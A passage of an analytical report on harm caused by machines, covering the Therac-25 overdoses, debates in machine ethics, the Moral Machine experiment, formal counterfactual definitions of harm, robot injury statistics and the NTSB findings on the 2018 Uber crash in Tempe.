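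Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they could type the correction fast enough to reproduce the fault. But fixing that fault would not have made the machine safe. In January 1987 a different error caused an overdose to a patient in Yakima, Washington. The program skipped a safety check whenever a certain counter was at zero. The counter went up by one each time a set-up routine ran, but it could hold only 256 values, so it kept returning to zero.

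Leveson and Turner warned against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a single programming error. They also pointed to the missing interlocks, the obscure error messages and the manufacturer, AECL, which had told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors.

The Therac-25 had very little autonomy, since it carried out a treatment that a person had entered, but Leveson and Turner's investigation of its accidents shows how to take harm seriously. They established who was hurt, how, and how badly, and said what would have prevented the accidents, without asking whether the machine was a moral agent.

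At least one philosopher, Helen Nissenbaum, used the Therac-25 to explain why it is so hard to hold anyone accountable for harm done by computers. In her computer ethics paper *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), she argued that many people contribute to a system, that they come to see programming errors as inevitable and find it easy to blame the computer, and that the companies that own the software disclaim liability for it.

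Some AI researchers thought that talk of exotic machines distracted people from ordinary dangers. In their 1998 paper *Just Another Artifact*, Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime argued that both the hopes and the fears about machine intelligence were exaggerated. They held that the real danger of AI, as with factories, advertising, weapons and political systems, was that the people in control might misuse it through carelessness or malice. Engineers had already agreed on an international safety standard for industrial robots by 1992.

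Harm may later have become the main subject. Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019) divide the ethics of robots and AI into two branches in *Machine Ethics*, their introduction to a journal's special issue. One branch is machine ethics. The other, which they call "by far the largest", concerns how developers, manufacturers and operators should behave to minimise the harms that come from poor design, inappropriate use and misuse.

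Winfield and colleagues give no figures for this, but their special issue was about the smaller branch, so they had no obvious motive to play it down. Their statement is weak evidence about 2005, however. They describe the ethics of robots and AI as a niche concern of a few engineers, philosophers and legal scholars before it became an international debate, and say that ethical principles for AI have proliferated since 2016, with seven sets in 2017 alone. The larger branch also includes a good deal of work that sets out principles and standards, such as declarations that AI should do no harm, rather than studying how harm happens.

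Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed the practical side of machine ethics in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. They searched eight databases, removed unsuitable papers from the 706 results, and followed up related work, which left them with 49 papers describing 48 machines. They excluded purely theoretical papers and any in which ethical behaviour was not the main focus, so the whole field was larger.

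### Reasons for the emphasis on moral behaviour

One reason, stated openly in the early papers, was the hope that work on moral machines would improve ethics itself. Anderson and Anderson argued for machine ethics in 2007 on the grounds that what machines do has ethical consequences, that people's fear of intelligent machines could put the future of AI at risk, and that the research might advance ethical theory. A programmer has to say exactly when one duty outweighs another, and may find that the theory has no answer to a question that a philosopher writing for other people can leave vague.

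Torrance shared this hope even though he took seriously the view that machines could have no moral status. He thought computer models of ethical reasoning might teach people a lot about their own moral attitudes. Tolmeijer and colleagues found the same motive in later work, where authors justified machine ethics either by the bad effects machines might have or by the prospect of understanding ethical theory better.

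This explanation has the best evidence, and it is plausible because philosophers can contribute more to a theory of duty than to the design of a brake. It accounts well for what they chose to study but less well for what they left out, since accidents also raise philosophical questions, as Nissenbaum's work on the Therac-25 had shown.

Some authors may also have felt that they had to settle what a machine is before judging what it does. Sullins came close to saying so when he put off discussing remotely controlled weapons because they are not moral agents. But neither he nor Torrance claimed that research on harm must wait for a theory of agency, so this explanation is partly inferred from the order in which they took up their subjects. The lack of such a theory would be a fair reason to postpone questions of blame, because a court would want to know whether a machine could be responsible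 for a death, but it is a poor reason to postpone prevention. A theory of agency would not have helped Hager and the operator, who found the fault in the Therac-25 by typing.

Another possibility is that philosophers regarded injury as the engineers' business. This is mostly an inference, since authors seldom say so outright, but *Ethical robots?* (2006), a post on a blog about the philosophy of information, offers some support. The writer was disappointed by a special report on robots in *The Economist*, which dealt largely with safety, legal responsibility and sex, and so contained "no ethics in the sense in which a philosopher would use this word". Someone who excludes safety from ethics is likely to leave injuries to others.

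Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen drew the boundary less sharply in their book *Moral Machines*. In a passage that Winfield and colleagues quote, they argue that people could trust a versatile machine working away from its owners only if its behaviour met appropriate norms, a requirement that "goes beyond traditional product safety". To minimise harm, the machine would have to take account of the possible harmful consequences of its actions. Wallach and Allen are concerned with harm, but they seem to take ordinary safety work for granted.

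That was risky, because engineers did not always accept their share of the work, as some participants at the Sanremo meeting had made clear. Even AECL's safety engineers left software errors out of their analysis. The usual methods of robot safety also don't cover some harms, such as the misuse of an owner's affection for a robot.

Few autonomous machines were in use around 2005, so there was little injury data to compile, which may also explain the neglect of harm. This, too, is an inference, and Anderson and Anderson, who were among the founders of the field, considered concern about the ethics of machines overdue. If scarcity had decided what philosophers wrote about, they would have written even less about moral reasoning than about harm, because machines that could reason morally were scarcer than machines that could hurt people. As late as 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of only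 five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all with very limited ethics and all in laboratories.

Authors often cited harm as their reason for writing and then stopped discussing it. Gips did this before the symposium. In *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), he began by asking how free-ranging robots ought to behave and what their top-level instructions should look like. He quoted Asimov's rule against injuring people as the best-known answer, but he treated it as a possible instruction for a robot and did not discuss the injuries it was meant to prevent. Duffy did something similar with the fear of extinction. This pattern is inferred from the papers, since no author says he dropped the subject, and it is better evidence that harm was neglected than of why.

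Authors who worked in this way could defend their approach with Scheutz's later argument that machines must reason morally to minimise harm. That defence would be more convincing if researchers had tested whether their machines reduced harm. Anderson and Anderson did test their later system, GenEth, by asking five ethicists whether they agreed with its decisions in several areas. Winfield and colleagues report that agreement ranged from 75 to 100 per cent. The most disputed cases concerned whether a carer should accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change the patient's mind. Like the comparison with human judgements that Moor had proposed, the test did not measure injuries.

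Winfield and colleagues also acknowledge that work on ethical robots had concentrated on how a machine chooses between actions. Before it can choose, a robot has to perceive that a person is at risk and what the risk is. The risk depends on circumstances such as how frail the person is and whether a nurse is in the room. The researchers say that perceiving all this is difficult even in a controlled setting.

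The five demonstrations varied in how closely they dealt with harm to people. One robot could refuse an order if it calculated that obeying would damage it. Another listened to a conversation between a patient and a healthcare adviser, and could warn the adviser that the patient had previously reacted badly to a medicine. This warning addressed a real danger to the patient, and the robot could give it largely because it had access to the patient's records.

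### The Moral Machine experiment

The best-known later study of machines and morality, *The Moral Machine Experiment* by Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza, Richard Kim and colleagues (2018), is about people dying but has little to do with preventing their deaths. Visitors to the study's website decided what a driverless car should do when its brakes failed. In each scenario, the car would kill one group of people or animals if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, with thirteen scenarios in a session.

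The scenarios varied in nine ways. Visitors might have to choose between people and pets, passengers and pedestrians, more lives and fewer, men and women, the young and the old, people crossing legally and jaywalkers, the fit and the less fit, or people of higher and lower social status. The ninth factor was whether the car had to swerve or could stay on course. Because the website generated the combinations at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each factor separately. The effect of age, for example, is the probability that visitors spared young characters minus the probability that they spared old ones, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. It was 49 percentage points.

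The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their answers into three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Taiwan. In the Southern cluster, which included many Latin American countries, the preference for people over pets was weaker and the preference for women was stronger.

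The visitors chose to take part, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. The very large number of decisions makes the estimates precise for those visitors but not representative of whole populations. This matters because Awad and colleagues hoped that the results would inform policy, although they did not think policymakers had to follow public opinion.

In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), John Harris, a philosopher at the University of Manchester, accused Awad and colleagues of reckless assumptions about what existing vehicles could decide and about the nature of morality and law. As he reconstructed their argument, researchers would survey the public's preferences, use the results to reassure buyers and manufacturers, treat public agreement as moral licence, and so obtain permission to program cars to spare some people and sacrifice others. He rejected each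 step and argued that a car should not face the choice at all, because no survey can give anyone the right to choose strangers to die.

Harris is right that a preference's popularity does not make it acceptable to act on. Many visitors favoured people of high social status over the homeless, and no decent regulator would write that preference into the rules for cars. His objection to the dilemma itself is harder to assess, because the way a car drives affects who is in danger even if nobody programs it to choose victims. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the experiment, replied to critics of such dilemmas in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2019). A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the people inside but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. A car that keeps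 further from lorries may similarly have to pass closer to cyclists. Even if no single journey involves a dilemma, the distance the car is set to keep affects who gets hurt over millions of journeys.

This is a good argument for studying how cars distribute risk, but a weaker defence of the experiment. An engineer deciding how much room a car should leave cyclists would need to know how often cars hit them at each distance and how badly they were hurt. The Moral Machine provides neither, because it fixes the deaths in advance and lets visitors choose only who should die. They could not choose better brakes, a lower speed or an earlier warning.

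In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex. Awad and colleagues contrasted this rule with the strong preference for the young among visitors to their website. The commission also said that designers should prevent critical situations, expressly including dilemmas, as far as practically possible.

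## What it means for a machine to cause harm

In this report, a machine harms someone when it makes them worse off, in a way that matters to them, compared with a stated baseline. A crash that kills a pedestrian is plainly a harm, but many effects of machines are harder to classify. A driverless car may injure its passenger while avoiding a worse crash, and a medical robot may leave a patient exactly as ill as the disease would have. The baseline needs the most care, because the same event can be a harm compared with one baseline and a benefit compared with another.

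Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of harm. Ben Bradley called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with more coherent ones. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, who quote him in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), think it has become too important to abandon. The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and people the Commission consulted had asked it to define the word.

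### Being worse off than otherwise

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an event harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. If a care robot gives a patient the wrong drug and the patient spends a week in hospital, we compare that week with the one the patient would otherwise have had. The comparison doesn't depend on the robot's intentions, so the account applies to machines as easily as to people.

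Joel Feinberg gave a narrower account in *Harm to Others* (1984), a book about what the criminal law may forbid. He held that harm, in the sense that concerns the law, is a wrongful setback to a person's interests. People have an interest in something, such as their health or savings, if they stand to gain or lose by how it goes. A setback is wrongful if it results from conduct that violates the person's rights without justification or excuse. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback, but the competitor has not wronged him.

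If a robot cannot act rightly or wrongly, it cannot wrong anyone. Under a strict reading of the wrongfulness requirement, a robot that breaks a patient's arm would therefore harm the patient only if some person's wrongful conduct led to the accident. That may suit criminal law, but it would be a strange rule for accident statistics. It seems better to count injuries by the setback alone, and to consider wrongfulness when deciding what anyone owes the victim.

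### Pre-emption, omission and the baseline

The counterfactual account goes wrong when a second threat would have caused the same outcome without the first, a problem known as pre-emption. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar case in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that it could not tell apart from a nearby rebel camp. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees, so the account implies that the drone did not harm them, which is hard to believe.

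Omissions raise the opposite problem, because too many of them count as harm under the account. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him. We can't solve this by ignoring omissions altogether, because some do cause harm, as when a surgical robot fails to remove a sponge before closing the patient's wound.

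The sponge case differs from the golf clubs case in what the person could reasonably expect. Beckers and colleagues point out that Robin's case would change if he were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs at the start of every season. They also note that leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one. These expectations set the baseline, and people can disagree about them.

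### Two definitions for automated systems

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula that a computer could use. They compare the action taken with a default action, such as giving no treatment or following the standard clinical guideline, which whoever asks about harm has to specify. Let *a* be the action taken, *a*₀ the default action, *x* the circumstances, *y* the actual outcome and *U* a number for how well off the person is. When the possible outcomes can be listed, the harm is:

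*h* = Σ P(*y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*a*₀, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

Here *y*′ is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P is the probability that it would have, given what actually happened. To calculate the harm, we work out how much better off the person would have been under each *y*′, counting zero if they would have been no better off, multiply by the probability, and add up the results. The formula for benefit reverses the subtraction, so it counts only outcomes that would have been worse.

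On average, the gain in welfare from choosing *a* over *a*₀ equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. A machine that maximises expected welfare will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues make a machine averse to harm by having it maximise *U* − λ*h* instead, where λ > 0 sets how much extra weight harm receives.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare, *d*, in place of a default action. An action that leads to outcome *o* harms a person if it meets two conditions:

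- *u*(*o*) < *d*: the person ends up below the default level.
- *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′): the action, rather than some alternative, caused *o* rather than a better outcome *o*′.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the amount of harm as max{0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*)}, using whichever alternative makes this largest. Harm is how far what the person got, *u*(*o*), falls below the default level, *d*, or below the better outcome, *u*(*o*′), if that is lower. For example, a 20 per cent tip is customary and the bill is $100, but Alice has only $5 in cash and no way to get more. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by $4, not $19.

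In this definition, Beckers and colleagues take an action to have caused an outcome if changing the action would have changed the outcome while certain other facts stayed as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and take away the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have robbed him, they leave out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve and find that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the analyst choose the paths that give the answer they want.

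Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which they think their rivals' definition wrongly implies harm. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had tried to save him. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him.

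This seems to me a real problem, because the step that gives the right answer about Batman gives a doubtful one about the officer. Choosing the paths by hand avoids this problem, but it relies on the judgement that a definition was supposed to replace.

Beckers and colleagues also apply their definition to a driverless car that finds a stationary car ahead on a motorway. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to react to an alert, but the car will crash in eight. It steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the crash would have. On the simple counterfactual account, the car did not harm Bob, because he would have been hurt more if it had done nothing. Beckers and colleagues hold that it did harm him, because hitting the fence caused his injury and the default is to arrive uninjured. They add a category of strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative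 would have been worse. The manufacturer can therefore admit that the car harmed Bob and still argue that steering into the fence was right.

Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved round the stationary car. If alerting him was a real option and he could have swerved as he claims, the car strictly harmed him. The definition cannot settle whether he is right, but it makes clear that the argument is about which options the car had.

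### Two robots with the same recovery rate

A numerical example shows how much the baseline matters. Of 100 patients with a disease, 50 would recover without treatment. Robot A saves 30 of the other 50 and hurts nobody. Robot B saves all 50, but its treatment stops 20 of the patients who would have recovered without it from recovering. Both robots end with 80 recoveries.

Recovery counts as 1 and failure to recover as 0, and the default action is no treatment. Robot A has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 30, while Robot B has a harm of 20 and a benefit of 50. Both add a net 30 recoveries (30 − 0 and 50 − 20), so a machine designed only to maximize recoveries could choose either. A machine with any aversion to harm (λ > 0) would choose Robot A, which scores 80 against 80 − 20λ for Robot B.

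Other baselines give other answers. The table shows the number of patients harmed under each.

| Baseline | Robot A | Robot B | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Treatment by Robot A | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Treatment by Robot B | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Recovery, with all three options available | 20 | 20 | 50 |

The last row follows from Beckers and colleagues' definition. Robot B would have saved the 20 patients whom Robot A fails to save, so choosing Robot A causes them to miss a recovery. The two robots then do equal harm. If Robot B did not exist, Robot A's harm under this definition would fall to 0, even though it would treat the same patients in the same way.

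The example adapts one by Richens and colleagues, in which the riskier treatment kills 20 per cent of patients whether or not they would have recovered. Only half of those patients would have lived without it, so its harm is 10 per cent, against 0 for the safer treatment. Beckers and colleagues put the harm at 20 per cent for the riskier treatment and 16 per cent for the safer one. The last figure is 16 per cent because 20 per cent of patients die under the safer treatment, and the riskier one would have saved four fifths of them.

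Beckers and colleagues think that no treatment is a bad baseline for medicine, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. In the first row of the table, for example, 50 patients fail to recover and the harm is 0. Richens and colleagues can answer that a hospital has a duty to treat, so the default should be the standard treatment. If that is Robot A, leaving everyone untreated harms 30 patients. I find this answer adequate, but it means that we learn little from a figure for harm until we know which baseline was used.

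We also couldn't measure the harm from recovery rates alone. A trial comparing either robot with no treatment would find that 80 in 100 patients recover with treatment and 50 in 100 without it. Those rates are consistent with harm to anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in 100, and Robots A and B are at the two ends of that range. To tell the robots apart, researchers would need to know how each treatment works, or which patients would have recovered without it.

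Most machine-learning systems maximise a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. A designer could lower the score for deaths under Robot B, but Richens and colleagues prove that no score of this kind is safe everywhere. If outcomes matter enough to the person affected, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the best-scoring policy needlessly harmful, even if the machine retrains after the change. A policy is needlessly harmful if another action would have done at least as well overall with less harm. The proof does not show that such a change is likely.

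They also tried their method on a model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose that improved symptoms most on average was 19.3 mg a day. A slightly lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the improvement. Harm here means having worse symptoms than with no drug, so the 90 per cent figure leaves out side effects.

Adding up harm across people also requires deciding whether it matters who is harmed. The 20 patients whom Robot B harms might be a random selection, or they might all belong to one poor minority. Many people would think the second case worse, although the total harm is the same. Beckers and colleagues suggest listing in advance the groups that need protection, and adding a penalty to the total when a group's average harm exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount.

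They are less convincing on small risks. They imagine a driverless car that has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident at the speed limit and half that chance at 80 per cent of the limit. They suppose that people still prefer the faster car because they treat such small chances as zero. Buyers may think that way, but a regulator should count the extra deaths, since over a billion trips the faster cars would kill about 1,000 people and the slower ones about 500.

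### Four ways a machine can be involved

These definitions omit the machine's role in the harm. A person may use the machine as a tool, as when an operator fires a missile from a remotely controlled drone. It may malfunction, as the Therac-25 did. It may work as its designers intended, but in a setting they did not foresee. Or it may select the harmful action itself, as when a car predicts the injuries from several manoeuvres and picks one.

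These distinctions are useful because they suggest different remedies, such as controlling who can use the machine, testing its parts, trying it in more settings, or changing how it weighs its options. But they are hard to apply to Scheutz's invented accidents. The vacuum cleaner that frightened the cat was working normally, and its designers had not thought of a cat sitting on it, so the accident looks like harm in an unforeseen setting. But the machine also selected the action, in a loose sense, because no person told it to start at that moment.

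Scheutz favours the second description, writing that the robot's decision to act is ultimately the cause of the harm. But if every movement that a person did not direct counts as a selection, nearly all harm by autonomous machines will fall into this group. A narrower test is whether the machine compared options that would affect the victim differently. The vacuum cleaner fails this test because it had no information about the cat. The car that steered into the fence is a borderline case, because its makers may have decided in advance which crash it should select.

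Unlike the vacuum cleaner, the warehouse robot detected its victim. Its designers had foreseen people nearby, but apparently not someone dashing past. Stopping harmed the worker, in that he would have been better off if the robot had driven on. But the rule that made it stop may well have protected him on other days, compared with having no obstacle avoidance in the warehouse.

Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute in medicine. A system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overlooks an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a doctor would probably have seen, while the hospital says that using the system was the best policy. I think both comparisons are legitimate, because the family's shows whether the system harmed this patient, and the hospital's helps in deciding whether to keep using the system.

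Scheutz's crying doll fits the four groups worst. Its voice and facial expressions are so realistic that its crying makes its toddler owner cry too. No person is using the doll to upset the child, it has not malfunctioned, and it has no options to compare. A toddler is also a foreseeable user of a doll. We need a fifth group for machines that do harm by working as designed in the setting they were made for.

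Scheutz calls the toddler's distress emotional harm. Feinberg distinguished passing hurts from setbacks to a person's interests, and a few minutes of tears might not make the child worse off on balance, especially if the child enjoys the doll the rest of the time. The case for calling it harm would be much stronger if the crying kept the child awake every night.

### Harm by a machine that cannot grasp moral reasons

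Scheutz also observes that these robots have no idea they have hurt anyone. Some philosophers use the term "autonomised harming" for cases in which an algorithm, rather than a person, decides whether to harm someone and whom. Current driverless cars and autonomous weapons can make such decisions without understanding that there is a moral reason against harming someone. A pedestrian's broken leg is just as bad an injury if software was driving. Any moral difference must concern whether anyone has wronged the pedestrian, or whether people should have handed the decision to software.

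A person's right not to be harmed usually goes with other people's duty not to harm that person. A machine that cannot understand duties does not seem to have any to break. If so, a driverless car that runs down an innocent pedestrian violates no right, and the pedestrian has simply had bad luck, as if struck by lightning. This is hard to accept, because people made the car and put it on the road.

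Judith Thomson allowed that something could violate a right without being a moral agent, which would mean that a machine could violate rights. Jeff McMahan objected that neither a falling boulder nor a charging tiger is subject to moral constraints, so neither can violate anyone's rights. Another suggestion is to program machines to behave as though they had duties. That might prevent many injuries, but a machine that follows such rules still does not know why they matter, so it is no more capable of wronging anyone than before.

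A better reply is that the people who delegate a task keep the duty of care. A hospital that lets a robot give out medicine owes its patients the same care as if a nurse gave it out. This covers most cases, because the machines now in use have makers and owners. It works less well when everyone took proper care and the machine did something nobody could have expected, which is where writers see a responsibility gap. But people also cause accidents without wronging anyone, as when a careful driver kills a child who runs into the road.

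Still, a person who has to sacrifice someone's interests can recognise what is being lost, care about getting the decision right, and think again when a case is unlike any before it, while a machine that only follows its programming does none of this. How much this difference in understanding matters depends on the decision. It is irrelevant to sorting recycling, but a defendant has good reason to want a judge who understands what a prison sentence means.

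Driving seems closer to the recycling in this respect. Human drivers rarely have time to reflect just before a crash, so if driverless cars injured fewer people, their lack of understanding would be a weak reason to keep them off the road. A commander choosing a target may have hours to think, and to call off the attack if the people in the building turn out to be civilians. Giving that decision to a machine is therefore much harder to justify, even if the machine hits the wrong building no more often than a commander would.

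## Physical injury by robots and automated vehicles

### Industrial robots

Industrial robots have injured people for longer than any other kind of robot, although most have hardly any autonomy. In 1979 a robot's arm struck and killed Robert Williams while he was fetching parts from a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Champagne writes in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* that Williams may have been the first person killed by a robot. Champagne gives the death one sentence, then asks whether blaming a machine with a jointed arm is more reasonable than blaming a cast-iron crane.

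*Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a similar death in 1984. A robot that moved cast parts from one machine to another crushed a worker between its back end and a steel safety bar. He had worked in die-casting for 15 years and had finished a week's training in robotics three weeks earlier.

Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched the official records of fatal work injuries by keyword and found 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017, or between one and two a year. In most of them, a fixed robot hit the worker while moving under its own power, and many happened during maintenance. The search would have missed any death whose record did not mention a robot. The records also don't show how many people worked near robots, so the count does not measure how risky the work was.

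*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 reported accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 that injured people working with robots. Manufacturing accounted for 355 of them, or 96 per cent. The study attributes this to manufacturers using 89 per cent of the country's industrial robots, but that is only part of the explanation. On those figures, a robot in manufacturing was about three times as likely to be involved in a reported accident as a robot elsewhere. The ratio is rough because only 14 of the accidents happened outside manufacturing.

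The oldest protection is to keep people away from the robot. A fence surrounds its work cell, and a switch on the gate stops the arm when someone opens it. This protects passers-by well, but a technician has to go inside to free a jammed part or teach the robot a new movement. The technician should lock the power off first. If the robot has to move, it should move slowly, usually at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the technician holds down a switch that stops it on release.

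Robots that share a space with people need other safeguards. One method is to measure the distance to the nearest person and stop the robot before they can touch. Suppose a robot takes half a second to react and stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the robot must begin to react while the person is at least that far away, plus the distance its arm will still travel and a margin for error. Another method allows contact but limits its force and pressure, with lower limits for the face than for the hand. The tool matters too, since an arm that moves with little force is still dangerous if it is holding a knife.

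ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in one part and the finished installation in another. Its 2025 revision added the guidance on working alongside robots, including the force limits, that had previously been in a separate document. It also added cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder who can change a robot's software may be able to remove its speed limit. All these safeguards can work on a robot that makes no moral judgements. They would not prevent every injury, since a worker could still run into a robot that had stopped correctly, as in Scheutz's warehouse example.

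### Surgical robots

Most surgical robots also have little autonomy, because a surgeon controls the instruments from a console. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) studied the reports about these robots that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. They wrote a program to extract the type of malfunction and the effect on the patient from the text of each report.

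*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a later review, cites 10,624 reports from an estimated 1.75 million operations, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. The most common specific failure, in 14.7 per cent of reports, was a piece of a burnt or broken instrument falling into the patient. Electrical arcing accounted for 10.5 per cent, instruments activating unintentionally for 8.6 per cent, and system or software errors for 5 per cent. In 7.3 per cent of cases the surgical team had to finish the operation without the robot.

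Dividing the reported deaths and injuries by the number of operations gives about 88 per 100,000. This may differ from the rate of harm caused by robots. Staff may not report an injury, or a hospital and a manufacturer may both report the same one. A patient who dies during a robotic operation might also have died in an ordinary one. If hospitals became more careful about reporting, the figure would rise even if patients were no worse off.

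For the same reasons, comparisons between types of surgery need care. Reported adverse events were about twice as frequent in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology (232.9 against 106.3 per 100,000 operations). Surgeons used robots less often in the first group, so inexperience may have contributed, but these operations can also be dangerous without a robot.

The reports are more useful for finding out what breaks. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 546 events in 521 reports on robot-assisted hip replacements between 2017 and 2021. Hardware failures during the operation made up 304 of them (56 per cent). An engineer could use that figure to decide what to fix first without knowing how many hip replacements went well.

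### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was the first person to die in a crash involving an autonomous test vehicle. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's records, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the crash to within fractions of a second.

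The car was travelling at 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other". It then predicted each object's path from where it had been and how objects of that type usually move. Herzberg was not at a crosswalk. Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing elsewhere, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

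| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
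| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been. Without that record it could not detect that she was moving and usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software treated her as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane. The sensors tracked her the whole time, but the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it was too late to steer round her, as it had planned to do a moment earlier.

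The car still did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path while the operator had a chance to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, so it did not brake hard to reduce the force of this one, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

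Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved her. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds (7 ÷ 5) to reach the hardest braking allowed, and it had only 1.2 seconds left. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, raised the limit on the rate of increase from 5 to 20, and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

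The Volvo also had built-in emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be too favourable, because Volvo had an interest in them and assumed perfect sensors. But Uber and Volvo got the two systems working together after the crash, so the conflict between them was solvable.

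Vasquez looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked afterwards. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

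Uber had made this failure more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It seldom checked the videos of its operators, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the eleven months up to February 2018. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and people who supervise a machine that rarely needs intervention tend to stop paying attention. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

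Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Polk (2019), a county attorney who took over the charging decision because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons in her letter. Prosecutors later charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

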